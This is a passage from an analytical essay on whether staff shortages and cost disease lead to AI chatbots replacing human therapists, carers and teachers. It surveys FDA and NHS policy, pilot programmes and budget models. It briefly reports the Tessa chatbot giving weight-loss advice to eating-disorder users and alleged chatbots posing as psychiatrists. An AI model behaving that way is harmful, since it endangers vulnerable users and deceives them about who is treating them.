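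The timing of release also matters, because a provider can learn from early users. Suppose a chatbot has a 60 per cent chance of bringing a net gain of 1 point per user each year, and a 40 per cent chance of bringing a net loss of 1. Immediate release has an expected gain of 0.2 in the first year. If the provider learns within that year whether the chatbot is harmful, and officials can withdraw it if it is, the expected gain is 0.6 in every later year. Waiting a year for a trial brings no gain in the first year and the same 0.6 in every later year, so immediate release is better. If officials can't withdraw the chatbot, immediate release has an expected gain of only 0.2 every year, and waiting brings a larger total gain by the end of the second year.

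The case for early release therefore depends on learning from use and being able to stop, and both are doubtful for chatbots. Companies seldom find out what happens to their users. Stopping is hard because people become attached. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) cites research in which users reported significant distress when an AI companion's behaviour merely changed. A council that has replaced its clinic with a chatbot also can't reopen the clinic in a month, because the counsellors will have found other work. Releasing a chatbot first to a randomly chosen part of a waiting list would make both learning and stopping easier.

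A company can also withdraw a service that its users want to keep. The therapy chatbot Woebot operated in more than 120 countries before it closed, and Slingshot AI withdrew its chatbot Ash from the United Kingdom in January 2026. Anyone who had given up a place on a waiting list to use one of these chatbots would have had to rejoin at the back.

### Machines for the poor and people for the rich

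Pugh calls one possible future the inequality model, in which "low-income people get the bot and wealthy people get the person". Her fieldwork suggests that human attention is already unequal. In Thomé's summary, the professionals who had enough time for each person served only the most affluent, while those serving poorer people were often overworked. Deploying AI on the grounds that it is "better than nothing" would bring it to poorer people first, because that is where the shortages are. The Nation's *We All Hate AI* likewise describes the human touch as a luxury good.

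The usual reply is that withholding the chatbot leaves poorer people with less and gives them no human in its place. Whether this is right again depends on p. Suppose, with the same illustrative figures, that every richer person sees a therapist and gains 10 points. If 20 per cent of poorer people would also have seen one, the average gain among all poorer people would have been 2 points. Giving all of them a chatbot instead raises that average to 3 (a gain of 4 less a harm of 1) and narrows the gap between rich and poor from 8 points to 7. If 40 per cent would have seen a therapist, the chatbot lowers poorer people's average gain from 4 to 3 and widens the gap from 6 to 7.

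The reply also treats the shortage as fixed. The New Republic reports that 1,797 more providers would meet basic demand in every rural U.S. area with an official mental health shortage. The official threshold is low, so that many providers would not give everyone a therapist, but the number is small enough that leaving people with nothing looks partly like a choice.

Some of the objection would remain even if the chatbot narrowed the gap. Pugh argues that people create a social bond when they see and understand each other, and that automation erodes this bond even when the pupil learns some algebra or the client feels a little better. If she is right, a town that gets its care from machines loses something that wouldn't show up in any client's score. Carrie Henning-Smith, the rural health researcher, told NPR she would be curious whether Mehmet Oz would want an avatar treating his own family.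 That is a fair question for an official who could fund a nurse instead, but it is a much weaker argument against giving the avatar to a patient who wants it and can't get a nurse.

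## Has the demand for AI weakened safety standards?

The last step in the argument, that demand for AI has weakened safety standards, is a claim about what regulators, companies and employers have done. A shortage might justify accepting weaker evidence without being the reason anyone accepted it. Most of the documented cases are American and concern health software. Schools and care homes rarely have an equivalent of premarket authorisation (a regulator's permission, based on evidence, to sell a medical product), so there is usually no such standard to weaken.

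### How pressure lowers a standard

Safety standards can weaken without anyone repealing a rule. A regulator may keep a rule but stop enforcing it for some products. A company may relabel an anxiety treatment as a wellness app for stress, which needs no approval. A buyer may skip evaluation. American states risk doing this when they track only the adoption of rural AI tools. Staff may get used to small violations.

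Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) how careful people come to accept such violations. He pictured an organisation's work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second overloads its staff, and crossing the third leads to accidents. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both tend to move it towards the accident boundary. People notice a deficit or exhaustion quickly, but they can't see how close they are to an accident, so every shortcut that does no harm looks safe.

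Suppose a clinician spends fifteen minutes reading the transcript of each session that an AI therapist conducts. When more patients join, she reads only the summary, which takes five minutes, and nothing goes wrong. Later she opens only the sessions that the software has flagged. If the software fails to flag a suicidal patient once in every 2,000 sessions, and she is responsible for 40 sessions a day, the first miss will come after ten weeks on average.

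Cost disease strengthens the managers' push, because the clinician's time becomes relatively more expensive every year. But Rasmussen's model can't show that a standard has fallen, since almost any accident looks like drift in hindsight. Testing for a decline would require records such as the minutes spent on each review before and after staffing became tighter, and nobody seems to have published these for AI in counselling, teaching or care.

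### The TEMPO pilot

The clearest case of a regulator setting aside its own rule is TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot the FDA announced in December 2025. Companies normally need premarket authorisation to sell software that treats depression. Under TEMPO, selected companies can offer their products to some patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, while still collecting data. The legal requirement stands, but the FDA chooses not to enforce it, a practice known as enforcement discretion.

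Under the terms in the FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), a company applies by describing its product and naming the rules it wants the agency not to enforce. These can include premarket authorisation, the rules for experimental devices, and the rules on informed consent and ethics boards. The FDA then asks some applicants for more information:

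- data showing that the product is "adequately safe", and grounds for a reasonable expectation that it could help patients
- a plan for limiting risks and monitoring how the product performs
- performance goals and a plan for the statistical analysis
- a schedule for reporting harms, for example every six months
- a date for applying for ordinary authorisation

A reasonable expectation of benefit is a much lower standard than proof of benefit. In return, the FDA limits who can take part. It plans to choose about ten companies in each of four areas: depression and anxiety, chronic pain in muscles and joints, and two groups of heart, kidney and metabolic conditions. It intends to reject products that could pose a serious risk, and patients must use the product alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. Companies can't use the waiver to sell the product elsewhere, according to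 the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*.

According to *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, providers must tell patients that the product is part of an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive some of their data. A patient could hear both facts without realising that the FDA hasn't judged whether the product works.

The same lawyers point out that the FDA has set no limit on how long a product may stay in the pilot, and hasn't explained how it would remove one. This is a serious omission, because early release is much easier to defend if officials can withdraw a harmful product quickly.

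The data may also be hard to interpret. People with depression can improve without treatment, as those on the Therabot trial's waiting list did. The FDA doesn't ask for a comparison group in its notice, and without one, a company following its own patients could mistake such an improvement for the effect of its product. Rare harms are harder still to detect, even with thousands of patients.

### Medicare's ACCESS payments

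TEMPO products are only for patients in ACCESS, a voluntary ten-year payment experiment that Medicare began in July 2026. Medicare has traditionally paid for each visit or procedure, but ACCESS makes recurring payments for managing a patient's condition and ties them to measurable improvements in health. Medicare can expel organisations that fail on quality, safety or results, and it will publish participants' results, adjusted for how ill their patients were.

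This is also where the cost of human time most directly affects the use of AI. In Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, calls the ACCESS rates low and says using technology to cut costs is "almost baked into the payment rate".

Suppose Medicare paid $200 a year for each patient and an hour of a clinician's time cost $100. A clinic could afford two one-hour sessions a year. If AI conducted the sessions and a clinician spent five minutes reviewing each one, the same money would cover 24 sessions, ignoring the cost of the software. If clinicians' pay then doubled while Medicare's payment stayed the same, the clinic would have to halve either the number of sessions or the time spent on each review. Paying clinics by results discourages careless treatment in general, but it gives them little reason to keep reviewing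 sessions carefully, because a single suicide would hardly change the average depression score.

### AI therapy by telephone

The FDA announced the first participant, the diabetes technology company Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. Dexcom's programme combines patients' glucose data with AI-generated insights to help them manage or prevent diabetes. According to the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the agency has not yet evaluated how effective the chosen products are for their uses in the pilot.

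By late August there were four participants. Cadence makes software for managing high blood pressure, and SonderMind makes an app for anxiety and depression that patients use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic, a London company whose earlier products did well in trials of engagement and session quality, offers an AI therapist. The FDA requires participants to be American, but a company qualifies if it has a US legal entity and tax number and keeps its device records in the US. Cadence's and Limbic's products use generative AI, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

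Limbic's service, Unpacked, provides 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice. Clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over. The service works on a landline, so it can reach people without a smartphone or good broadband. To get into the pilot, Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies. It planned to start offering the service on 27 August 2026.

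Limbic stresses that a clinician remains responsible for every patient, but the AI conducts the session, so this is substitution under human supervision. The safeguards depend partly on choosing suitable patients. MedTech Dive reports that Unpacked is unsuitable for people with several conditions, and that SonderMind's app is not for anyone with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. These exclusions are sensible, but some patients hide suicidal thoughts, and others develop them after joining.

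### What the FDA has authorised

As of 29 September 2026, the FDA had authorised no generative AI product for mental health. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status tracker from an app maker, reports that none of the 1,614 entries on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices on that date was such a product. Joining TEMPO doesn't count as authorisation.

Whether the FDA has authorised generative AI for any other condition depends on the definition. The Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive in September that the agency had not. But Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a law firm's commentary, reports that in December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc's diabetes app, which patients talk to through a large language model. A fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose and the model only handles the conversation, which may be why the department doesn't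 count it.

Psychiatric software without generative AI still gets through the ordinary process. In July 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app for the "negative" symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that its maker had results from a phase 3 trial, the late-stage testing regulators usually expect for a new drug. But few products get this far. The review *Digital Mental Health* searched FDA records from 1996 to May 2026 for authorised psychiatric software and related devices, and found only 26 relevant ones.

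### Psychiatric apps in the pandemic

In April 2020, the FDA made a broader exception that let any company sell software for treating psychiatric disorders during the COVID-19 emergency without getting premarket authorisation, registering the software or reporting corrections or recalls. Companies still had to test the software, analyse its hazards, protect it against hackers and tell users to contact a doctor first. The FDA aimed to make such products more widely available and reduce exposure to the virus, according to Covington's *FDA Issues COVID-19 Policy for Certain Digital Health Solutions* (2020).

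The policy is strong evidence that unmet need can lead a regulator to relax a rule. *Advancing digital health* presents it as a response to the growing need for mental health care, and says that more than three times as many American adults reported symptoms of psychological distress in April 2020 as in April 2018. *It Is Time to REACT* warned that the policy could add to the confusion in a market that already had little evidence behind it.

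However, the sudden need came from a pandemic, not from decades of slow productivity growth. The exception also ended. The public health emergency expired in May 2023, and the psychiatric policy was due to lapse 180 days later, on 7 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The FDA's *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations for Medical Devices* confirms that the policies covered by this timetable are no longer in effect. The FDA restored its rule even though it could have cited the shortage of mental health staff at the time as a reason to keep the exception.

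At least one company used the exception to sell a product before it was authorised. Akili started selling EndeavorOTC, a video game for adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, in 2023 and got FDA clearance for it in 2024.

### Wellness gadgets and advice for clinicians

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised two policies on which products need its review. One covers low-risk "general wellness" products, which promote healthy living, and the other covers software that advises clinicians. The revisions let more wearable devices report bodily measurements, and more software give clinical advice, without review. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) explains that the agency kept closer oversight where software replaces a clinician's judgement or affects urgent decisions.

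Under the wellness policy, a chatbot's legal status depends heavily on what its maker claims. An app that promises to reduce stress can count as a wellness product, but an app that promises to treat an anxiety disorder can't, even if both would have the same conversation with the same user. This loophole predates the January revision. In 2020 the FDA already listed apps for relaxation and a positive outlook among products that it doesn't regulate as medical devices.

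Officials' reasons for the January changes had little to do with a lack of counsellors or carers. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, praised the changes for promoting innovation and capital investment, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *FDA Issues Updated Guidance Loosening Regulatory Approach to Certain Digital Health Tools* quotes him as wanting to "get out of the way as a regulator". The agency also issued the revisions without first asking for public comment, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026). A watch that measures its wearer's body doesn't replace a therapist or a teacher, so the FDA relaxed this standard without the kind of shortage that the causal chain requires.

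### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's AI policy office can relax state rules for companies that agree to test a product under its supervision. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI works without them.

A later pilot would extend this idea to psychiatry. Constantin (2026) reports in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that the virtual clinic has raised $17 million and plans to have AI renew some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients. Someone who runs out of an antidepressant because no psychiatrist has a free appointment may relapse. But deciding that a patient is stable is itself a clinical judgement, and a patient who is getting worse may give the same answers as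 last month.

Access to care is a plausible motive for these pilots, but it doesn't explain the scheme that let Utah relax its rules. The state created that scheme in 2024 for AI in all industries, partly to attract companies.

### Conditional recommendations in England

British officials have been more open about shortages. In 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments, recommended several digital therapies for anxiety and depression while their makers were still collecting evidence. It gave long waits and unmet need as reasons for acting early. Most were structured courses of cognitive behavioural therapy with support from a practitioner, not generative AI.

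NICE accepted weaker evidence that the products worked and were worth the money, but it still required them to meet medical device regulations and the NHS's standards for digital products. A shortage can justify something close to this. But these requirements protected patients less than they might appear to, because makers of software in the lowest risk class could certify it themselves. Limbic's products were the first AI for mental health in Britain to reach a higher class, IIa, which requires an outside body to check them.

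### A helpline and its chatbot

An employer can lower a standard without a regulator's involvement. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States ran a helpline with a few paid staff and up to 200 volunteers. In March 2023, shortly after the staff voted to form a union, the association told them the helpline would close. It planned to keep offering a chatbot called Tessa. The association cited long waits and the legal risk from a growing number of callers in crisis, while helpline staff accused it of trying to break the union.

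Researchers designed Tessa as a course to prevent eating disorders and wrote its replies in advance. In a randomised trial with 700 women, it reduced concerns about weight and shape, but the researchers had not tested it as a substitute for a helpline. The company that ran the software later added generative AI. In May 2023 users reported that Tessa was recommending calorie counting and weight loss, which can make an eating disorder worse, and the association took it offline days before the helpline closed.

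The standard fell first when the association gave the chatbot a more prominent role than the trial had covered, and again when the company changed the software without repeating the trial. High demand may have contributed to both, but the association still had people willing to answer the phone, so a lack of staff doesn't explain why it closed the helpline.

### Woebot's closure

Competition can weaken protection even if the rules don't change. The scripted therapy chatbot Woebot closed in June 2025 while its maker was seeking FDA approval. Cooper and colleagues say it closed because the agency had not worked out how to regulate such a system and because it faced competition from products built on large language models whose makers had not sought approval. They add that most earlier companies that sought approval for mental health tools without AI went bankrupt during the process or soon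 after.

Suppose 100,000 people use a tested chatbot and another 100,000 use an untested one. If the untested chatbot grows to a million users, the share of people using a tested one falls from half to about 9 per cent. If the tested chatbot's maker then runs out of money, the share falls to zero.

The FDA has so far concentrated on products that claim to treat illness. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the chair said they would not focus on widely available tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Companies that make medical claims therefore face an expensive process that does not apply to ChatGPT, which far more people use. A free product that skips the trials would undercut one whose maker pays for them, even in a country with plenty of therapists.

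### Did shortages cause the changes?

If shortages are the main cause, decision-makers should mention them, and standards should fall most where services are scarcest.

| Case | Reasons given at the time | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| FDA pandemic policy, 2020 | Access to treatment, less exposure to the virus | None needed |
| NICE recommendations, 2023 | Long waits, unmet need | Tight NHS budgets |
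| Tessa, 2023 | Long waits, legal risk | Dispute with a new union |
| Woebot, 2025 | Difficulty of getting approval | Untested competitors |
| TEMPO, 2025–26 | Access, innovation | Deregulatory politics, low Medicare rates |
| Wellness and decision-support policies, 2026 | Innovation, investment | Deregulatory politics |
| Utah pilots, 2026 | Access, innovation | Competition to attract AI companies |

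Expanding "access" can mean helping patients who can't find a clinician, or merely putting a new product on sale. In the FDA's announcement of TEMPO, officials spoke of expanding access, encouraging innovation and keeping pace with technology, but none of them mentioned a shortage of clinicians. Limbic's chief executive did say that Unpacked was meant to address a shortage of mental health professionals, but his company benefits from the exception. Stated reasons are weak evidence in any case, because citing a shortage is easier to defend in public than admitting a favour to an industry.

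The pandemic policy and the NICE recommendations fit the shortage explanation well, since officials relaxed requirements where patients couldn't get treatment and kept some safeguards. The January 2026 policies don't fit it. TEMPO is harder to classify. Three of its four areas have nothing to do with counselling, but managing diabetes or high blood pressure also takes up the time of nurses and doctors, who are in short supply in parts of the United States.

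Deregulatory politics explains the American changes since 2025 at least as well as demand for AI does. The Trump administration has called for faster adoption of AI and fewer rules that slow it down, and Makary's comments in January match that aim. But Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had loosened its wellness exemption without changing how it regulates AI that counts as a medical device. In a discussion paper from August 2026, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

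Companies also lobby for changes. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) describes a telehealth trade group's requests for joint federal and state test schemes, and for advance plans that let a company update a cleared product without a new application each time. The group also wants manufacturers to be accountable for their products, so it isn't simply asking for weaker rules. The requests came after TEMPO had started, so they can't have caused it, though other companies may well have lobbied earlier.

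This step in the argument is therefore weaker than the earlier ones. Shortages have led officials to relax some requirements, usually temporarily or for a limited group of products, and shortages make other relaxations easier to defend. But politics and competition seem to explain more of what has happened in the United States since 2025 than shortages do. Cost disease is a more indirect cause, visible mainly in Medicare's payments, which seem too low to cover many hours of human therapy.

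### Places that tightened their rules

Some governments have become stricter about AI despite staff shortages. Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025 and Rhode Island followed in June 2026, although both states have areas with too few mental health professionals. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had posed as licensed psychiatrists. England's education department strengthened its safety standards for AI products in schools in January 2026, the same month the government announced its plans for AI tutors, though the standards are guidance and not law.

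These cases show that a shortage doesn't force a government to lower its standards, but it may still influence them. Illinois might have acted sooner, or gone further, if every resident had been able to see a therapist. The American measures followed reports of suicides and of chatbots claiming to be clinicians, the kind of visible harm officials most fear being blamed for.

The bans also don't affect most of the demand. They apply to services offered as therapy, so someone in Illinois who can't find a therapist can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot. A service like Unpacked, where a clinician reads the transcripts, would have much more trouble operating there.

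## Could society pay for enough human carers, teachers and counsellors?

Officials would find it easier to refuse untested AI if everyone who needed a counsellor could see one. Baumol's calculations suggest that a growing economy can afford this, but someone still has to raise the money and find people willing to do the work.

### Baumol's optimism

In the Canadian magazine Policy Options, Baumol projected recent American trends a century ahead. Health care would take 62 per cent of the average person's income in 2105, up from 15 per cent in 2005. But if real incomes grew 2 per cent a year, the remaining 38 per cent would buy more than three times as much as the remaining 85 per cent did in 2005.

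The economist Joan Robinson had explained this to him more simply. She wrote to him that the real cost of anything is the human labour it takes, so if productivity rises in every industry, even slowly in some, everything takes less labour than before.

The Incidental Economist's *The Cost Disease*, a commentary on Baumol's 2012 book, points out that whether society pays for more carers depends partly on what people want. Americans spend a smaller share of their income on food than they did a century ago, because food became cheaper and people can eat only so much, and this leaves money for health care. If people instead want ever larger houses and more holidays as these become cheaper, they may choose not to pay for more carers, even though they could.

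Baumol conceded that "the poor will still be with us" and that some of the money would have to pass through governments. He had warned in 1995 that governments short of money tend to raise spending on these services only about as fast as general prices, so the spending buys less of them each year.

Households whose incomes lag behind have the same problem, even in a country that could easily afford their counselling. Suppose an hour of counselling costs a cleaner two hours' pay today. If counsellors' pay grows 2 per cent a year after inflation and hers grows 1 per cent, the same hour will cost her about 2.8 hours' pay in 35 years. It will also take twice as large a share of a pension that rises only with prices.

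### How automation affects public budgets

AI could make it harder for governments to share the gains, because it may shift income from workers to the owners of machines. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, which Spencer Bastani and three other economists published in November 2026, estimates the effect for the European Union. Most EU countries tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for health care and education mainly from taxes. The model starts from a budget identity in which every amount is a share of the economy's value added:

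D = S − a·L − b·(1 − L) − c·(1 − S) − X

D is the government's deficit before interest payments, S is spending on public services, and L is the share of income that goes to labour. The tax rates on labour, capital and private consumption are a, b and c. X is all other taxes minus pensions, other benefits and other spending. If the tax rates and X stay the same, the deficit changes by

ΔD = (1 + c)·ΔS − (a − b)·ΔL

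Automation increases the deficit if public services take a larger share of the economy or labour's share of income falls. EU governments tax labour at about 37 per cent and capital at about 20 per cent, so they lose revenue worth about 0.17 per cent of total income for each percentage point of income that moves from labour to capital.

To work out what happens to the cost of services, the model divides all work into tasks. Machines do some of them and people do the rest. The cost of a unit of output is

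P = k^m · W^(1 − m)

where k is the cost of doing a task by machine, W is the cost of having a person do it, and m is the share of tasks that machines do. Based on how much of each sector's income goes to capital, m is about 54 per cent in the market sector and 22 per cent in public services.

Suppose machines take over another 5 percentage points of tasks in both sectors. Market firms can produce more cheaply, so they compete for workers until wages rise by 2.8 per cent. Public services benefit from automation too, but they use more labour per unit of output, so the higher wage affects them more. By the model's equations, public services become about 0.9 per cent more expensive relative to market goods. If automation advances only half as far in public services, as in the paper's benchmark, the increase is 1.5 per cent.

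The benchmark is a large change. A fall of 5 points in labour's share of corporate income took the world from 1975 to 2012. What it does to the budget depends on how many services the government decides to provide:

| Provision of public services | Growth in services | Services' share of the economy | Change in deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (the same school places, treatments and care hours) | 0% | Falls by about 2 points | −1.54 points |
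| As much as possible without a larger deficit | 7.3% | Falls from 18.3% to 17.6% | None |
| Follows demand (what households would choose at the true cost) | 11.3% | Rises by less than 0.1 point | +0.87 points |

If services follow demand, output grows by 12 per cent, but the deficit still rises by nearly one point of value added. Almost all of this, 0.79 points, comes from the shrinking tax base, because labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 points. The higher relative cost of services adds only 0.09 points. That figure probably understates the pressure from services, because demand for them grows no faster than income in the model, whereas historical evidence suggests that it grows faster.

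These results support Baumol's view that society can afford these services. Closing the gap of 0.87 points would take only about 8 per cent of the extra output. But growth doesn't close it automatically, so a government would have to raise taxes, charge fees or let services lag behind demand. Andersen and Kreiner (2016) showed that changes to income tax could preserve both public services and every household's welfare. However, average tax rates would have to rise at every level of income, and voters may object to that.

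Automating public services faster can increase the government deficit. If market automation advances by 5 points and public services keep up with demand, the deficit rises by 0.83 points when those services aren't automated and by 0.92 points when they are automated equally. Automation makes services cheaper, but the extra income it creates goes to lightly taxed capital, and richer households want more services. Automating public services saves the government money only if provision lags behind demand. AI that makes teachers or doctors more productive without replacing them is better for the budget because it lowers the cost of services without shrinking the tax base.

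### What the budget model assumes

The benchmark assumes that firms can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed world price. If the capital stock can't grow, which is more realistic in the short run, wages fall by 9 to 10 per cent, because displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs while machines become more expensive. Public services then become cheaper, and if they follow demand, the deficit rises by 0.47 points. Carers would be easier to hire, but only because everyone else's pay had fallen.

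Ownership of the added capital affects the deficit even more. If foreign investors own all of it and pay tax on it in their own countries, the EU's deficit rises by 2.9 points, whether or not services grow. If governments instead tax the capital where firms use it, the deficit rises much less, by 0.8 points when services follow demand. Europe could face the larger increase if foreign companies own the AI that replaces its workers.

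The model also assumes that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If they rose only with prices, spending on them would fall by about 2 points of value added, more than enough to cover the deficit, but many people who need care live on those pensions. The model assumes that everyone who loses a task to a machine finds other work, so it leaves out unemployment benefits and lost income tax. It also includes defence and administration in public services, so the figures are only a rough guide to teaching and care.

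### Will people spend more on human work?

Imas expects private spending to support more jobs in relational work as AI makes other things cheap. On this view, cost disease is "a feature, not a bug", because every pound spent on a human service is somebody's income.

Imas's evidence comes mostly from what rich people buy now. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Industries of this kind employ nearly 50 million Americans. He also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop.

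Imas predicts only which industries will employ people in rich countries. He accepts that labour's share of total income may fall, and he is more worried about poorer countries that depend on exporting goods AI could make cheaply. In the interview with Patel, he said economists lack data on how demand for different goods and services responds to prices.

The spending habits of the rich are also a poor guide to spending on services that governments buy. A family with enough money can hire a private tutor if it wants one, but a nursing home resident whose care the state funds can't hire a second night nurse, however much she would value one. In her case, Imas's prediction depends on voters being willing to pay more tax.

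Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, challenges the more ambitious hope that a taste for human service will keep labour's share of income high. Trammell grants that this could happen, because machines can multiply in a way that people can't. If the value of one more machine-made good fell by more than half each time the number of such goods doubled, people would eventually spend most of their money on each other's services. He thinks this won't happen, because inventors keep creating new goods that people want. Weapons and legal services also stay valuable however many there are, because each side wants more than its rival.

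Human services also take up the buyer's time. In a simplified version of Trammell's formula, a person's enjoyment is

(1 − h)·N + h

where h is the share of time spent with a human performer or helper, and N is the quality of the best machine alternative, with the human version set at 1. If N is above 1, the person does best by choosing h = 0, even if the human service is free. Someone with astonishingly good films at home might turn down a free theatre ticket.

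The formula suits entertainment better than care. Entertainment is optional, but an old person may need help to get dressed, and a dying person may want a human there however good the machine is. Imas also objects that performers are the wrong comparison, since education and care are far larger industries. Trammell is describing a distant limit, and he expects that wages could rise even as labour's share of income falls. A country could hire all the carers it needs long before reaching that limit, though it might have to tax capital to pay them.

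In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns suspects that a few people at the top of each relational field would take most of the rewards. That worry fits online personalities, who can reach millions, much better than night carers, who can look after only the people in their building. She also notes that social skills are about as heritable as IQ. This concern does apply to care, because some people who lose office jobs will lack the patience to look after someone with dementia.

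### Would displaced workers take care jobs?

American telephone companies began replacing their operators with automatic exchanges around 1920, and the change took about twenty years. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) found that young women entering the labour market afterwards found other work, for example in offices and restaurants. But ten years later, the existing operators were less likely to be working, and those who had jobs were more often in lower-paid occupations. In the interview with Patel, Imas called a slow "drip" of this kind one of the worst outcomes, because governments respond quickly to a jump in unemployment but may ignore people who gradually move into worse jobs.

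Low pay is an obstacle to moving into care. The median American customer service worker earned $20.59 an hour in 2024, so one who became a home care aide at $16.78 would take a pay cut of nearly a fifth. A software developer on the median salary would lose about three-quarters of their pay. Counselling pays better, at about $59,000 a year, but usually requires a master's degree and a long period of supervised practice.

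People take these jobs when they have fewer alternatives. Ann Huff Stevens and colleagues (2015) found that American nursing homes had more staff when unemployment was high, and that fewer old people died. Markus Nagler, Marc Piopiunik and Martin West (2020) found that Florida teachers who had started their careers in recessions raised pupils' maths scores by about 0.1 standard deviations more than other teachers did. Recessions seem to push some able people into teaching who would otherwise have taken better-paid jobs. Care homes and schools could benefit in the same way if AI permanently reduced pay for office work, without losing the staff again when the economy recovered.

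The evidence on retraining is less encouraging. A large randomised evaluation of the main American federal job programmes, published in 2017, found that offering people money for training did not clearly raise their earnings within two and a half years. Programmes that train people for particular local jobs have done better. Project QUEST in San Antonio paid for low-income adults to train mainly for health care jobs and gave them regular counselling. In a randomised trial, participants earned about $5,000 a year more than the control group six years later. Most participants were women who had applied to join, so the result may not hold for older workers from other fields, such as programmers, who don't want to retrain as nurses.

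### Higher pay

Better pay increases staffing within months, mainly because more existing staff stay. In a 2019 experiment in Virginia, Daphna Bassok and colleagues offered randomly chosen early-years teachers up to $1,500 if they stayed in their jobs for eight months. In childcare centres, the offer cut the share who left in that time from 30 to 15 per cent. Small children benefit directly because they don't have to get used to a new carer. But some of the teachers who stayed might otherwise have moved to another nursery, so the total number of childcare workers may have risen by less than the number of departures fell.

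Krista Ruffini (2022) compared American counties with different minimum wages and found that nursing homes lost fewer staff where the minimum rose. Those homes also had fewer inspection violations and fewer deaths among residents. Higher pay therefore seems to improve care as well as fill posts.

Adult social care in England employs the equivalent of about 1.2 million full-time workers. Paying them all £2 an hour more would cost roughly £5 billion a year, including employers' taxes. That is less than 0.2 per cent of British GDP, but few care homes could afford their share unless councils and residents paid higher fees. Pay would also have to keep rising with wages elsewhere to stop the gap with other jobs from opening again.

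### More training places and wider licences

England has shown that a government can train therapists quickly. When it began its public talking therapy service in 2008, it planned to train 3,600 new therapists and treat 900,000 people in three years, with £309 million of new money. Many trainees learned on the job for a year, supervised by more experienced therapists, to give guided help for milder anxiety and depression. Training a psychiatrist, by comparison, takes more than a decade. About half of those who complete treatment now recover by the service's own measure, though some would have recovered anyway.

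The United States could also afford to fill its projected shortage of about 200,000 psychologists and counsellors. If each cost $150,000 a year, including an office and administration, the total would be $30 billion a year, or about 0.1 per cent of GDP. It would be harder to find enough people to train and enough experienced clinicians to supervise them.

Licence reform can expand care faster, because it lets people who are already trained do more. Diane Alexander and Molly Schnell (2019) studied American states that allowed nurse practitioners to prescribe without a doctor's supervision, and found that mental health improved and fewer people died by suicide, especially in places with few psychiatrists. The change needs little public money, but it mostly increases access to medicines and does less for someone who needs an hour of conversation each week.

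Loosening the rules can also lower quality. Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao (2011) found that stricter American childcare regulations reduced the number of centres, mostly in poorer areas, and raised quality, mostly in richer ones. Relaxing those rules would presumably create more places for poorer families but worsen care for some children, a trade-off uncomfortably close to the one AI companies offer.

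### Recruiting abroad

Immigration has added care workers faster than any other measure. After Britain made it easier to hire care workers from overseas in 2022, English employers recruited about 80,000 in one year and 105,000 in the next. Some agencies charged migrants illegal fees or brought them over for jobs that didn't exist. A government can also easily cut off this supply, as Britain's did when it closed the route to new recruits from abroad in July 2025.

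Immigration seems to benefit nursing home residents. David Grabowski, Jonathan Gruber and Brian McGarry (2023) found that American nursing homes had more staff and better results for patients in areas that received more immigrants.

Recruiting nurses from poorer countries doesn't always leave those countries with fewer nurses, although the usual objection is that it takes nurses they have paid to train and still need. When the United States opened more visas to foreign nurses, so many Filipinos enrolled in nursing schools that about nine new nurses qualified for each one who left, according to Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides. The Philippines had private colleges that could expand quickly, and a country without them could end up with fewer nurses.

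### Lay counsellors

The Friendship Bench in Zimbabwe offers counselling without professional counsellors. Community health workers, many of them grandmothers, train for little more than a week and then meet patients on wooden benches outside clinics. Over six sessions they help each person list their problems, choose one and plan practical steps to deal with it.

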